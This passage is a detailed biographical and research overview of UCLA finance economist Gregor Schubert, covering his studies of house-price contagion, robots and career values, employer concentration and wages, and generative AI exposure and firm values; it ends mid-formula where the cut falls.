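# Gregor Schubert: finance economist at UCLA Anderson studying labor and AI

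## Training, appointment at UCLA and the turn to AI

Gregor Schubert is an economist and an assistant professor of finance at the UCLA Anderson School of Management, the business school of the University of California, Los Angeles. He studies labor markets, housing and, since 2023, the economic effects of generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or code on request. In his AI research, he mostly measures where the technology could be useful, who has adopted it, and what they gain from it.

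Schubert earned a bachelor's degree in economics from Princeton in 2011, with a minor in theater, and a master's in Barcelona in 2014. The years come from Coursalytics' *Gregor Schubert*, a copy of his UCLA biography, which lists the master's under Universitat Pompeu Fabra. Equitable Growth's *Gregor Schubert* lists it under the Barcelona Graduate School of Economics. Pompeu Fabra is one of the institutions behind that school, so both almost certainly refer to the same degree. Before Harvard, he worked in litigation consulting and in strategy consulting for banking, industrial and consumer goods, and health care.

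Schubert completed a PhD in business economics at Harvard in 2021 and went from there to UCLA Anderson, according to ProMarket's *Gregor Schubert*. His advisers were the urban economist Edward Glaeser, the labor economist Lawrence Katz, and the finance scholars Jeremy Stein and Adi Sunderam. His research has stayed close to the intersection of those fields and includes an early study of how wages are affected by employer concentration, the degree to which a few employers do most of the local hiring for an occupation. UCLA Anderson Review's *Gregor Schubert* lists him as an assistant professor of finance, a title he still held in February 2026.

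### Housing, robots and the problem of cause

Schubert went on the academic job market with a paper on why house price booms spread to some cities and not others. He circulated the first version from Harvard (Schubert 2021) and revised it heavily a year later. Between 2000 and 2007, real house prices grew by 41% in Boise, Idaho, and by 2% in Wichita, Kansas. In the revised version, *House Price Contagion and U.S. City Migration Networks* (Schubert 2022), he explains such differences by migration. When a local boom raises prices in a city where land for building is scarce, some workers leave for cheaper places, and they tend to go where earlier leavers went. Their arrival raises prices there, even if that city had no boom of its own. Net migration to Boise from Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Jose alone equaled almost 4% of Boise's population between 2000 and 2007. The average city receives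 recorded inflows from only 30 of 722 possible areas a year, and 80% of those origins are the same a decade later. Schubert estimates that, for a city with average migration links, a rise of 10 log points (roughly 10%) in house prices across its migration network raises its own prices by 4.0 log points within five years. In National Mortgage Professional's *Plotting For Profits On The Home-Price Highway*, he likened migration to an "escape valve" for differences between places.

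In *The Real Effects of Household Financial Constraints*, Aiello, Kotter and Schubert (2023) followed 2.9 million household moves between 1996 and 2021. They compared what each household paid for its next house with a price predicted from that house's earlier sales and neighborhood prices that month. For every dollar gained on the old house, sellers overpaid by about 6 cents on the new one, or $5,900 for the average gain. (The figure was 7.9 cents in an earlier version, which UCLA Anderson Review covered.) They think that buyers with more money to spend put less effort into finding out what a house is worth, because the overpayment is larger where comparable sales are few or erratic, and smaller among long-time residents who move within their own county and presumably know the market. They also checked whether hidden renovations could explain the result, and found no sign in building permits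 that buyers with large gains chose recently renovated houses more often.

Simply comparing sellers' gains with their overpayments would mislead, because negotiating skill affects both. A skilled negotiator sells her old house for a high price and buys the next one for a low price, so a large gain goes together with a small overpayment, which hides any effect of the money. Aiello and his co-authors therefore used an instrumental variable, a method that recurs throughout Schubert's work. An instrumental variable is a source of variation that shifts the supposed cause but affects the outcome only through it. They used the change in the median house price in the seller's old zip code. A neighborhood boom enriches good and bad negotiators alike, so if sellers from booming zip codes overpay more, negotiating skill cannot be the reason. However, a household that moves a short distance may meet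 the same boom at both ends, which could affect the purchase price directly, so they also control for prices in the place of purchase. No test can fully establish that such controls suffice, so readers have to judge the argument case by case. In the migration paper, the instrument combines wage shocks in distant cities with the shortage of building land there.

Schubert's study of industrial robots applies the method to careers. In *Career Values and Labor Market Shocks*, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2024) define an occupation's "career value" as the long-run value of the earnings a worker can expect after starting in it, including earnings from the jobs it usually leads to. They estimated these career paths from more than 18 million online résumés and combined them with local wages. They used robot adoption in the same industries in Europe as an instrument for American adoption, because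 it reflects technical progress in robotics but should not directly affect American careers. For each robot added per 1,000 workers, career values in the area fell by roughly 1.3%. About three-fifths of the loss came from lower wages and just over a third from worse career paths. "It's your trust in your future income that's really being affected," Schubert said in *Think Your Job Is Safe From Robots?*, an article in his school's magazine, UCLA Anderson Review.

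Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, that an increase of one standard deviation in career values is associated with about 23% more new housing permits per head. Permits measure construction, so the finding is only indirect evidence about homeownership. In an earlier version, *Career Values for Labor Markets* (2024), they wrote that falling career values "led to" less construction, but the newer abstract describes the two only as "associated". Press coverage such as Chicago Booth Review's *How Robots Damaged the American Dream* focused more on spending and votes than on housing.

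### From robots to generative AI

The résumés in the robot study stop in 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Schubert turned to generative AI in May 2023, when he, his UCLA colleague Andrea Eisfeldt and Miao Ben Zhang of the University of Southern California put out a working paper on how ChatGPT's release affected the stock market value of firms. Studies of remote work and of household use of ChatGPT followed.

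He and Eisfeldt also surveyed the young field in the working paper *AI and Finance* (Eisfeldt and Schubert, 2024), which treats generative AI both as a shock to firms and as a new research tool. The *Annual Review of Financial Economics* published the survey the next year as *Generative AI and Finance* (Eisfeldt and Schubert, 2025), with an abstract that follows the working paper's closely and in places word for word.

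The survey shows the idea on which nearly all of Schubert's AI research rests, that a job is a bundle of tasks. O*NET, the US database of occupations, lists the tasks that make up each one. Eisfeldt and Schubert take the loan officer as their example and sort six of the job's tasks by what a language model could do for them:

| Task of a loan officer | Exposure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Compute payment schedules | Direct | 1 |
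| Write to applicants or creditors to settle questions | Direct | 1 |
| Analyze an applicant's finances and credit | Indirect | 0.5 |
| Explain the available loans to customers | Indirect | 0.5 |
| Approve loans within set limits | None | 0 |
| Meet applicants in person | None | 0 |

"Direct" means that a chatbot alone would cut the time for the task by at least half, and "indirect" means that it would need other software to do so, such as a tool that gives it access to the bank's records. If these six tasks were the whole job and counted equally, the occupation's exposure would be 3 divided by 6, or 0.5. The average across all American occupations, weighted by employment, is 0.27. Exposure is 0.62 for computer occupations, 0.18 for health care and almost twice the average for finance. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored the loan officer's tasks and generated a reason for each score,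 so the numbers depend partly on how well a model of that generation could assess what such models can do.

Two jobs with the same overall exposure to AI can still face different prospects. O*NET separates an occupation's core tasks, which are essential to it, from its supplemental tasks, which are not. Overall exposure differs little among the large finance occupations, but the core tasks of loan officers, financial managers and financial advisers are less exposed than those of accountants, auditors or insurance underwriters. Eisfeldt and Schubert attribute this to the importance of dealing with people in the first group. They expect that a firm may restructure or cut a position when AI takes over its core tasks, whereas a worker relieved of supplemental tasks may become more valuable.

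### Exposure, adoption and value

In a talk at a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conference on May 19, 2026, Schubert distinguished between exposure to generative AI, its adoption and its economic value, which public debate often confuses. Exposure is the share of an occupation's, firm's or household's activities for which generative AI could in principle be useful. Adoption is actual use, and economic value is the resulting benefit or cost. The talk is transcribed in the Atlanta Fed's *The Economic Value of Generative AI* (2026).

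A job with a high exposure score is therefore not necessarily in danger. The technology may replace workers, which lowers demand for them (substitution), or make them more productive, which can raise demand (complementarity). The score is the same in both cases. Exposure also does not guarantee use, since a firm may lack the data or skilled staff it needs to use the technology.

Schubert uses job postings to observe AI adoption in firms. Employers describe a new hire's duties in them, and companies such as Lightcast, which supplied the résumés for the robot study under its former name, Burning Glass, collect them by the million. At the Atlanta Fed he showed a posting for a product specialist at a real estate fund whose duties included working with "JLL GPT", apparently an in-house chatbot. Such a posting shows that the firm uses generative AI and in which job. Eisfeldt and Schubert found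 that the share of finance and insurance postings that mention generative AI skills rose from zero before ChatGPT to around 1% by mid-2024. Postings are better suited to comparing firms than to counting users. The 1% figure probably understates use because it misses employees who take up a chatbot on their own and firms that train their existing staff and hire nobody, although some employers may mention AI mainly to look modern.

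Value is the hardest of the three to pin down. For a rough figure Eisfeldt and Schubert multiply, for each occupation,

employment × annual wage × 50% × exposure,

where the 50% is the assumed gain in productivity on exposed tasks. The sum over all occupations is about $1.4 trillion a year, of which $91 billion falls in finance. The calculation takes wages as a fair measure of what workers produce and supposes that every exposed task really does get faster, which is to say that it turns exposure into value by assuming full adoption. It also leaves out any adjustment by firms and workers. Schubert himself called estimates of this kind "very rough, and ultimately wrong in the long run", and he expects them to rise as models improve.

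### AI in the classroom and at the conference table

The other half of the 2024 survey is practical advice. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Eisfeldt and Schubert list five uses of language models in financial research. A model can classify text, for instance by rating the mood of an earnings call. It can turn documents into embeddings, which are strings of numbers that are close together when the documents have similar meanings. It can search a large collection of files before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Researchers can also have it simulate survey respondents or suggest hypotheses, which they should then test with standard econometric or experimental methods. Eisfeldt and Schubert evidently use language models themselves, since they thank ChatGPT, NotebookLM, Claude and Perplexity in the working paper for "helpful discussions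 and research assistance".

At UCLA Schubert teaches managers to use AI agents, systems that break a broad instruction into steps and carry them out in order. He thinks agents are why generative AI will matter more than spreadsheets or web search did. An agent can now be asked for the biggest problem that each S&P 500 company raised in its earnings calls and deliver a report the next morning. He said at the Atlanta Fed that the same job would have taken an analyst several months three years earlier. He assumes that all his students use AI, and much of his teaching is about checking the results, which he calls "process hygiene". This can mean looking at the intermediate steps, or having people classify a sample by hand and comparing the model's answers with theirs.

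The same concern shapes his view of research. He likes to describe AI as working "middle to middle" rather than end to end. It can write code, clean data and review literature, but the researcher finds the question and the data beforehand and has to validate and explain the results afterwards. He compares this to how senior professors have long worked with research assistants.

In spring 2026 he and his colleagues tested part of this. For a UCLA conference called Human x AI Finance, they encouraged researchers to write papers with AI, then built an AI system that reviewed all the submissions and picked the four to invite. They wanted to see how the profession might sort through the large number of machine-written papers they expected. Schubert said he was surprised that experience still mattered, with better AI-assisted papers coming from seasoned researchers and from people who had worked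 more with the tools. He gave no figures and did not say whether human readers or the AI system had judged the papers' quality. If the system judged it, the result may partly reflect the system's biases.

The organizers also had several people score papers as a benchmark for the AI reviewer, and the human scores varied widely. The AI's score predicted the average human opinion better than any single human reviewer's did, and Schubert concluded that AI might offer "a biased but lower variance way of reviewing papers". That would appeal to an editor who can get only one or two referees per paper. But the average opinion of a few reviewers is only a proxy for a paper's quality, and a system that tracks it closely will also reproduce whatever the reviewers collectively get wrong. A journal can average out human disagreement by adding referees, but the bias Schubert concedes would lead one AI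 system used everywhere to repeat the same error on every paper.

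## How employer concentration affects wages

*Employer Concentration and Outside Options* (2024), Schubert's main study of wages, estimates how much less Americans earn where a few employers do most of the hiring. He began the study at Harvard with Anna Stansbury, now a labor economist at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Bledi Taska of Burning Glass Technologies.

Their starting point is that a worker can bargain for more if she could plausibly leave. Her pay depends partly on what she produces and partly on her outside options, the other jobs she could realistically take. In the simplest version of their model,

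wage = β × value of what she produces + (1 − β) × value of her outside options,

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for her bargaining power. Jarosch, Nimczik and Sorkin (2021), in *Granular Search, Market Structure, and Wages*, explain why the size of her employer matters here. A firm does not compete with its own vacancies. If a nurse quits a hospital that does 60% of the local hiring, then 60% of the vacancies she comes across will be at the hospital she has just left, so she has less to threaten with. Economists call an employer's power to pay less than workers produce "monopsony power". Concentration is only one source of it. Job searches are costly and jobs differ in hours, location and much else, so even an employer with many rivals has some.

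### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of employer concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared hiring shares of all employers in a market. With shares in percent, it ranges from almost 0 in a market with very many tiny employers to 10,000 in a market with only one. Two invented towns, Ashby and Birch, have five hospitals each. In Ashby each hospital posts 20% of the nursing vacancies, while in Birch one posts 60% and the other four post 10% each.

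Ashby: 5 × 20² = 2,000

Birch: 60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000

Birch scores twice as high as Ashby with the same number of employers because squaring the shares gives the large hospital most of the weight. The index divided by 10,000 is the chance that two vacancies picked at random belong to the same employer, which is 20% in Ashby and 40% in Birch.

Schubert and colleagues calculated the index for each occupation in each metropolitan area from about 249 million online job postings between 2011 and 2019. The median worker in 2019 faced an HHI of 137, about what 73 employers of equal size would produce. For the worker at the 95th percentile it was 1,845, slightly below Ashby's. Most Americans do not work in concentrated markets. The figures are approximate. Almost a third of the postings name no employer, and they treat each of these as coming from a separate one, which lowers the index. They also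 count all franchises of a chain as a single employer, which raises it.

### Separating cause from correlation

Workers in concentrated markets earn less on average, but this alone does not show that concentration lowers pay. In Equitable Growth's *Employer concentration suppresses wages for several million U.S. workers* (2021), Stansbury describes how decline in a local labor market can lower pay and also raise concentration, because businesses shrink or close. When a very productive firm expands, however, it may raise both concentration and average pay, which would hide any harm from concentration.

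Schubert and his coauthors therefore need changes in concentration that are unrelated to the local economy, so they use the national hiring of large firms as an instrumental variable. In their hypothetical example, the insurer State Farm is the biggest employer of insurance agents in Bloomington, Illinois, but not in Amarillo, Texas. If State Farm's brand improves and it hires more agents everywhere, concentration will rise more in Bloomington than in Amarillo, for a reason unrelated to either city's economy.

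To predict such changes, they start with each firm's share of a city's postings for an occupation in the previous year. They then assume that the firm's postings there grow at the same rate as its postings in all other cities, and calculate the resulting HHI. The result depends on which firm expands. If the large hospital in Birch belongs to a chain that increases its hiring by 20% nationwide, its share rises to 64% and the HHI rises from 4,000 to about 4,450. If one of the small hospitals belongs to that chain instead, the HHI falls to about 3,890. They then test whether wages are lower where predicted concentration is higher. They compare cities within the same occupation and year and control for anything that affects pay across a whole city, so neither a national shortage of nurses nor a boom in Houston can produce the result.

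The method assumes that a firm's national hiring helps predict its local hiring. Among firms that recruit for an occupation in at least five metropolitan areas, 10% faster growth elsewhere is associated with about 3.5% faster growth locally. Among all firms, the figure is only 0.2%, so the method depends on these large firms.

An expanding firm also adds jobs, which tends to raise wages. The authors control for actual and predicted growth in postings, and note that any demand effect they missed would make their estimates too small. It would be a more serious problem if fast-growing firms happened to be in places where pay in that occupation was going to lag anyway. The authors can only partly test for this, by comparing each local occupation with itself over time.

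### Jobs in other occupations

The HHI is calculated as if all jobs in a market were equally good and jobs outside it didn't matter. That assumption fits some occupations much better than others. Using 16 million résumés from Taska's company, covering 2002 to 2018, Schubert and his coauthors calculated how often people who change jobs also change occupation. The share is 24% in the median occupation, 13% for registered nurses and 32% for bank tellers. Moves between two occupations often go mainly in one direction, because someone with specialized skills can move into retail sales more easily than a salesperson can move into a specialized job.

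For each occupation and city they then calculate the value of the jobs outside it:

outside options = Σ π(o→p) × [s(p,k) ÷ s(p)] × w(p,k)

o is the worker's own occupation, p is another occupation and k is her city. The sum Σ runs over all occupations except her own. π(o→p) is the probability that someone who leaves a job in o moves to p, taken from the résumés for the whole country. s(p,k) is p's share of jobs in the city and s(p) is its national share, so their ratio is above 1 when jobs in p are more common in the city than nationally. w(p,k) is the average hourly wage in p in that city. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of tellers who change jobs go into customer service, that these jobs are 1.5 times as common locally as nationally, and that they pay $20 an hour. Customer service then adds 0.10 × 1.5 × $20 = $3 to the index for tellers.

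Wages in neighboring occupations may rise for the same reasons as wages in the worker's own occupation, so Schubert and his coauthors use an instrument here too. They replace local wages with average wages for the same occupations in the rest of the country, and current job shares with those of 1999. They find that a 10% rise in the value of outside options raises pay in the worker's own occupation by about 1%. In 2019, statisticians in Baltimore earned 12 log points more than those in Houston, and by this estimate better outside options in Baltimore could explain half of the gap.

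### The estimates and how they have changed

In the January 2024 version, moving from the median to the 95th percentile of employer concentration lowers wages by 6.3% on average (6.5 log points, or hundredths of the natural logarithm of the wage). In the quarter of occupations that workers leave least often, such as registered nurses and security guards, wages fall by 10.1% (10.7 log points). For a nurse earning $73,300, the median salary that Equitable Growth quotes, that would be about $7,400 a year. In the quarter that workers leave most often, such as bank tellers and counter attendants, wages fall by 3.3% (3.4 log points, given as 3 in the abstract).

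These figures are a good deal higher than the earlier ones. Stansbury went on the job market with the January 2021 draft, Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2021), and a revision followed a year later, Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2022). Converted to percentages, the estimated wage losses are:

| Draft | Years of data | Average | Least mobile quarter | Most mobile quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 2013–2016 | About 3% | 4–8% | None detected |
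| February 2022 | 2011–2019 | 2.6% | 7.0% | Close to zero |
| January 2024 | 2011–2019 | 6.3% | 10.1% | 3.3% |

The last two drafts cover the same years, so the increase must come mainly from changes in the estimation method. The estimate for the most mobile workers changed the most in relative terms. The 2022 results seemed to rule out a loss of more than 1.3 log points for this group, but the central estimate two years later was more than twice that.

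Tests in the 2024 version also show how much the estimates depend on such choices. The main estimates give more weight to markets with more workers. If every local market counts equally, the average loss falls to about 2% and the loss for the least mobile quarter to about 3%. Schubert and colleagues take this as a sign that small, unusual markets do not explain their result. That is a fair reading, but the drop also leaves the size of the effect quite uncertain. When they compare each local occupation only with itself over time, the loss for the least mobile workers is about 4%. They expect a smaller number from this test because the official wage data pool three years of surveys, which blurs year-to-year changes. The pattern across occupations is more reliable than any single figure, since the least mobile workers lose the most in nearly every test.

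No journal had published the paper by March 2026. On her CV, Stansbury (2025) listed it as "Reject & Resubmit" at the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, and Stansbury (2026) lists it under the more favorable "Revise & Resubmit" at the same journal. The latest revision, dated July 2025, is titled *Employer Concentration and Wages: Evidence from Large Firms' Hiring Shocks*, so the 2024 estimates are not final.

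### Antitrust as a targeted response

American antitrust authorities had long used concentration to decide which mergers to examine more closely, but only in the markets where firms sell. Several legal scholars and economists wanted them to do the same in the markets where firms hire. In a 2021 article for ProMarket, Schubert and Stansbury agreed, provided that the authorities also consider how easily workers can move to other occupations.

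Schubert and his coauthors compare cashiers with nurses. A cashier at a department store that hires most of the local cashiers can become a waitress or a customer service representative, and nearly a third of cashiers who change jobs leave the occupation. A nurse in a city with one hospital usually can't make that kind of switch, because even nurses who leave nursing usually stay in health care. A regulator who looks only at concentration within an occupation would waste effort on the cashiers and might miss a moderately concentrated market for nurses. Research on hospital mergers by Elena Prager and Matthew Schmitt supports the distinction. Mergers that sharply raised concentration lowered the pay of nurses and pharmacy workers but had very little effect on the pay of food service, laundry and cleaning staff.

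Schubert and Stansbury also argued that antitrust could do little about employer concentration. The 2021 estimates implied that only about 10% of the workforce lost 2% or more of their pay to it, and concentration in local industries had on average been falling for decades. This limits how far concentration can explain inequality and stagnant pay, though it is often suggested as a possible cause, as Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2023) note in a brief for the Cato Institute. Most concentration also arises because large firms grow or small ones fail, and merger control does not address either. For those cases, Schubert and Stansbury suggest minimum wages, wage boards that set pay for an industry or occupation, and stronger unions. They would also make it easier for workers to leave their employers by restricting non-compete agreements, loosening excessive licensing rules and building more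 housing in high-wage cities. The housing proposal fits Schubert's work on migration, in which scarce building land drives workers out of expensive cities.

### Is concentration a good measure of employer power?

Economists have objected to regressions on concentration for decades, at first in studies of product prices. Arnold (2020), in *Mergers and Acquisitions, Local Labor Market Concentration, and Worker Outcomes*, names two of the main problems: researchers have to decide where a market ends, and many things affect both concentration and earnings. Other critics add that concentration has no single theoretical effect on prices or wages. Schubert and colleagues reply that labor markets have at least one clear channel, because higher concentration always worsens workers' outside options, all else equal. They use their instrument to address the problem of common causes.

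The 2024 version goes further than the 2021 article in defining the boundaries of the labor market. It defines a separate market for each occupation, which includes every other occupation that takes at least 1% of its job changers. Moving from the median to the 95th percentile of concentration in these wider markets lowers wages by about 13%, and the effect no longer differs by a statistically significant amount between mobile and immobile occupations. Regulators could therefore apply one measure to both cashiers and nurses. However, with a 2% cutoff the estimated effects are smaller and some of the differences return, so a regulator would have to defend a somewhat arbitrary cutoff.

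The wider markets also give a better estimate of who is affected. About 14% of the 117 million workers in the data earned at least 2% less in 2019 than they would have in a market of median concentration (the abstract rounds this up to "one in six"). The affected workers include 46% of registered nurses and 82% of pharmacists, but only 3% of retail salespeople. The 92% figure for hairdressers is a reason for caution, because it depends on counting all the salons in a franchise chain as one employer.

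Estimates of the effect vary widely between methods. Azar, Marinescu and Steinbaum (2017), in *Labor Market Concentration*, found that posted wages were 17% lower at the 75th percentile of concentration than at the 25th. In Schubert's data, the same comparison implies wages about 4.5% lower. Azar and his co-authors relied on the number of employers in the same occupation elsewhere, which may pick up national trends in that occupation. The State Farm method removes such trends, so the lower estimate is probably more credible.

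A further difficulty is that many firms pay nearly the same wage for a job wherever it is, as Hazell, Patterson and colleagues, including Taska, found in *National wage setting* (2025). Such a firm will not respond to a larger share of hiring in Bloomington by cutting pay there. Average pay in Bloomington could still fall if the firm's rivals took advantage of the weaker competition. But it could also fall because the growing firm pays less than its rivals and now employs more of the town's agents, which would be little evidence of employer power. Large firms usually pay more than small ones, so the firm's growth may well raise average pay instead, but averages for a whole occupation in a city cannot separate these effects.

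Schubert and his co-authors largely accept the most serious objection to using their estimates in antitrust, which is that the estimates hold productivity constant. A merged hospital may run more efficiently than two separate ones and pay its nurses more than either did, even if it pays them a smaller share of what they produce. The estimates therefore cannot predict how wages would change if a regulator blocked a particular merger or broke up a large employer. Schubert and Stansbury already wanted authorities to weigh both effects in 2021. Where size makes a firm more productive, they would rather let it stay large and use minimum wages or collective bargaining to get workers a share of the gains.

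## Generative AI exposure and the stock market value of firms

When a technology makes work more productive, the gain can go to a firm's owners, its workers or its customers. Schubert's main AI study estimates how much investors expected owners to gain from ChatGPT. The first draft, *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023), came out in May 2023. Bledi Taska, a co-author of the concentration study, had joined the project by November (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2023). A much fuller draft (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) is dated March 2024 but includes company profits up to the third quarter of that year.

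The study is almost certainly forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*. Sudheer Chava of Georgia Tech, who moderated Schubert's May 2026 session at the Atlanta Fed, said the journal would publish one of the papers Schubert had just presented. He didn't name the paper, but the only other candidate was the newer study of households. Schubert still cited the firm study as a 2025 working paper in *Organizational Technology Ladders* in August 2026.

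### From tasks to firms

The exposure measure starts from the 19,265 tasks that O*NET lists for 923 occupations. A task passes the exposure test if AI can halve the time it takes with no loss of quality, a criterion that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues developed with OpenAI. In the 2023 draft, a task that fails the test is in category E0, and one that passes with the existing chatbot alone is in E1. Tasks in E2 need further software or data to achieve the time saving, and tasks in E3 need a model that can process images. The 2024 draft uses the three scores from the loan officer example (1, 0.5 and 0).

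GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the tasks one at a time, using a prompt that contained the rubric, two worked examples, the task and the title of the occupation. The rubric described what language models could do, so the scoring did not have to rely on the model's information about its own abilities. On a sample of tasks, its answers mostly matched those of human research assistants, and they varied less between runs than the assistants' answers varied between people. It rated 14% of tasks as directly exposed and 22% as indirectly exposed.

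A firm's exposure is the average across its occupations, weighted by how many people work in each. The employment figures come from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles them from LinkedIn and other online profiles. For an invented insurer with three occupations of 20 tasks each, the calculation looks like this:

| Occupation | Share of staff | Direct tasks | Indirect tasks | Unexposed tasks | Exposure |
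|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims clerks | 50% | 8 | 6 | 6 | (8 + 3) ÷ 20 = 0.55 |
| Sales agents | 30% | 3 | 8 | 9 | (3 + 4) ÷ 20 = 0.35 |
| Building staff | 20% | 0 | 2 | 18 | (0 + 1) ÷ 20 = 0.05 |

Firm exposure = 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.39

That is half a standard deviation above the average of 0.35 for the 2,518 listed American firms in the study. The average for all American workers is lower, at 0.27, perhaps partly because manual workers are less likely to have a LinkedIn profile. Exposure averages 40% in white-collar occupations and 9% in blue-collar and service occupations, and it tends to rise with pay. Earlier waves of automation mostly affected routine or manual work. Among the 100 largest companies, IBM ranks first, while Starbucks, Walmart and UPS are near the bottom. About a week before the first draft came out, Bloomberg reported that IBM would pause hiring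 for 7,800 jobs that AI could do.

### The two weeks after ChatGPT

A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so it can respond to a new technology years before the profits arrive. An event study uses this by measuring how prices move just after a piece of news. Eisfeldt and her co-authors ranked firms by exposure, divided them into five groups, and calculated the return on an "Artificial Minus Human" (AMH) portfolio. This portfolio buys the most exposed group and sells short the least exposed, so it gains if the most exposed firms do better. Larger companies count for more in both groups.

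From November 30 to December 14, 2022, the portfolio earned 0.44% a day after adjusting for the overall market, or about 5% over the 11 trading days. Controlling for four other standard risk factors, including firm size and profitability, lowers the daily figure to 0.35%. The portfolio showed no clear trend in the three months before the release, and the gain did not reverse in the three months after. Eisfeldt and colleagues put the cumulative return through March 31, 2023 at over 9%. Part of the later rise came just before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, but they do not count this as a second test because investors already knew the model was coming.

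These results describe a gap between two groups of firms, so they do not show how much ChatGPT added to the stock market as a whole. They also rest on one event. Paul Whelan (2025), in a discussion also titled *Generative AI and Firm Values*, asks whether the shock was permanent and whether prices rose because investors expected higher profits or because they would accept a lower return. He recommends studying more events, such as the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek, and examining analysts' forecasts directly.

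Analysts' forecasts in the 2024 draft support the first explanation. After ChatGPT's release, analysts raised their forecasts of 2023 earnings per share by 2.6% more for a firm with exposure one standard deviation higher. Forecasts for the next two years also rose more, but not by a statistically significant amount. Forecast and actual revenues hardly differed by exposure, which suggests that analysts expected lower costs rather than higher sales. Actual gross profits, as a share of assets, rose by 0.13 percentage points more at the more exposed firms. However, by the draft's rough calculation, the new forecasts justified a 6.7% rise in a firm's value, much more than the 1.7% implied by share prices in the two weeks.

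### Other explanations, and the role of data

Eisfeldt and colleagues find that the gap hardly changes when they compare firms within the same industry. They make this comparison because exposed firms might have gained from selling AI, as the chipmaker Nvidia did when it more than doubled in value in 2023, rather than from having staff who can use it. Industry explains only 31% of the differences in exposure between firms. The result does not depend on technology companies either. The portfolio earned 0.38% a day without the information sector and professional and technical services, compared with 0.35% for all firms on the same measure.

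They also measure AI products directly, in four ways: a language model's reading of each firm's annual report, a count of AI terms in the report, a Goldman Sachs list of likely winners, and the share of staff with AI skills. A firm with exposure one standard deviation higher gained 1.7% more over the two weeks. It still gained 1.4% more when they control for industry and all four measures, so AI sales are an unlikely explanation. Office-based firms might have done well in those two weeks for other reasons, such as news about interest rates, which are harder to rule out, although controls for size, profitability and physical assets make little difference.

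The gain was larger at firms with more data. The authors measured how much data a firm had from its annual reports and the share of its staff in jobs that involve managing data. A company with years of customer service records, for example, can use them to build a better chatbot for its support staff. The authors add that such data belong to one firm and are hard to copy, so new competitors should find it difficult to erode the gains.

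Events in early 2026 cast doubt on this last point. In February and March, the shares of many software companies fell after Anthropic and OpenAI released tools that competed with their products, an episode known as the "SaaS (software as a service) apocalypse." Chava noted at the Atlanta Fed that these were the data-rich companies investors had expected to gain. Data can help a firm use AI in its own work, but they offer little protection if customers can get the product from a chatbot. This does not invalidate the event study, which measured what investors believed in December 2022 and set product effects aside. The 2023 draft had also allowed for such losses. In real estate and rental, more exposed firms did worse than less exposed ones, and the authors suggested that new entrants might displace them.

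A later study of returns also suggests that investors came to associate gains from AI with different jobs. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured the growth of AI use from January 2024 to April 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to more than 400 language models. They then estimated how closely each company's shares moved with that growth. Shares in the fifth of companies with the strongest positive link later returned 0.6% a week more than those in the bottom fifth. The link was weaker than average for occupations that involve a lot of analysis and stronger for those that involve a lot of dealing with people. Analytical jobs are among the most exposed in Schubert's data, so by 2024–2026 investors no longer seem to have treated an analytical workforce as a clear advantage.

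Borri and colleagues describe their results around new model releases as similar to the 2022 finding. However, they rank companies by past share price movements rather than by tasks, and existing exposure scores explain less than 2% of the differences between occupations on their measure. The companies that gained may therefore not be the ones with exposed workforces. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and many of its customers are developers.

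### Are workers replaced or made more productive?

A firm can profit from AI by replacing workers or by making them more productive. In May 2023, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang wrote that they did "not take a stand" on which of the two explained their result. In the 2024 draft, they favored replacing workers as the explanation, based on evidence about core and supplemental tasks.

O*NET classes a task as core if it scores high enough on both relevance and importance to the occupation. Correcting errors is a core task for proofreaders, while writing maintenance manuals is a supplemental one for architects. A chatbot that wrote the manuals could raise demand for architects if there is enough other work for them. Whether the task is core or supplemental, the firm's owners gain only if workers and competitors do not take the whole benefit. The authors assume that they do not, and cite Schubert's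 study of employer concentration, among other work, in support.

The authors compared job postings between January 2022 and August 2023, and wages up to October 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. The changes below are for an occupation with exposure one standard deviation higher, relative to less exposed occupations:

| Source of the exposure | Job postings | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Actual mix of tasks | −8% | −0.6% |
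| Core tasks only | −14% | −1.4% |
| Supplemental tasks only | +8% | Increase |

The average fall in wages is not statistically significant in the 2024 draft, but the larger fall for core tasks is significant. The last two rows describe extreme cases. In the typical exposed occupation, 77% of the exposure comes from core tasks. The estimates imply that postings rise only where supplemental tasks account for more than about 63% of the exposure, so they point to lower demand in most exposed occupations.

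Companies that employ many programmers and analysts might have posted fewer such jobs because they were struggling in 2023. The authors check this by comparing occupations within the same firm and month, and find a similar pattern. Firms might still have been cutting back on office jobs in particular after the hiring boom that followed the pandemic. A firm with exposure one standard deviation higher cut its postings for highly exposed occupations by 11%, but its employment in them fell by only 0.6% by the end of 2023. These figures are compatible because a firm that stops hiring shrinks slowly, but the employment figure is a better guide to how many workers had been affected by then.

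### Dessaint's objections

Olivier Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, praises the study but asks whether it assumes its conclusion. Its measure counts only time saved, so a tool that helped an analyst make a better forecast in the same time would score zero, even though it would make her more productive. The measure may therefore pick out the tasks in which AI is most likely to replace labor. Dessaint sees no easy remedy but suggests using a country where ChatGPT was not available as a comparison.

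Because of this definition, the study shows only that substitution prevailed in the first months where AI saves time, and it provides little evidence about jobs that AI improves in other ways. The definition does not guarantee a finding of substitution, since saving time can also raise demand for a worker, as the estimates for supplemental tasks suggest.

His second objection is a matter of arithmetic. If s is the share of a firm's exposure that comes from supplemental tasks, the 2024 estimates imply

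effect of exposure on firm value = 0.380 − 1.937 × s.

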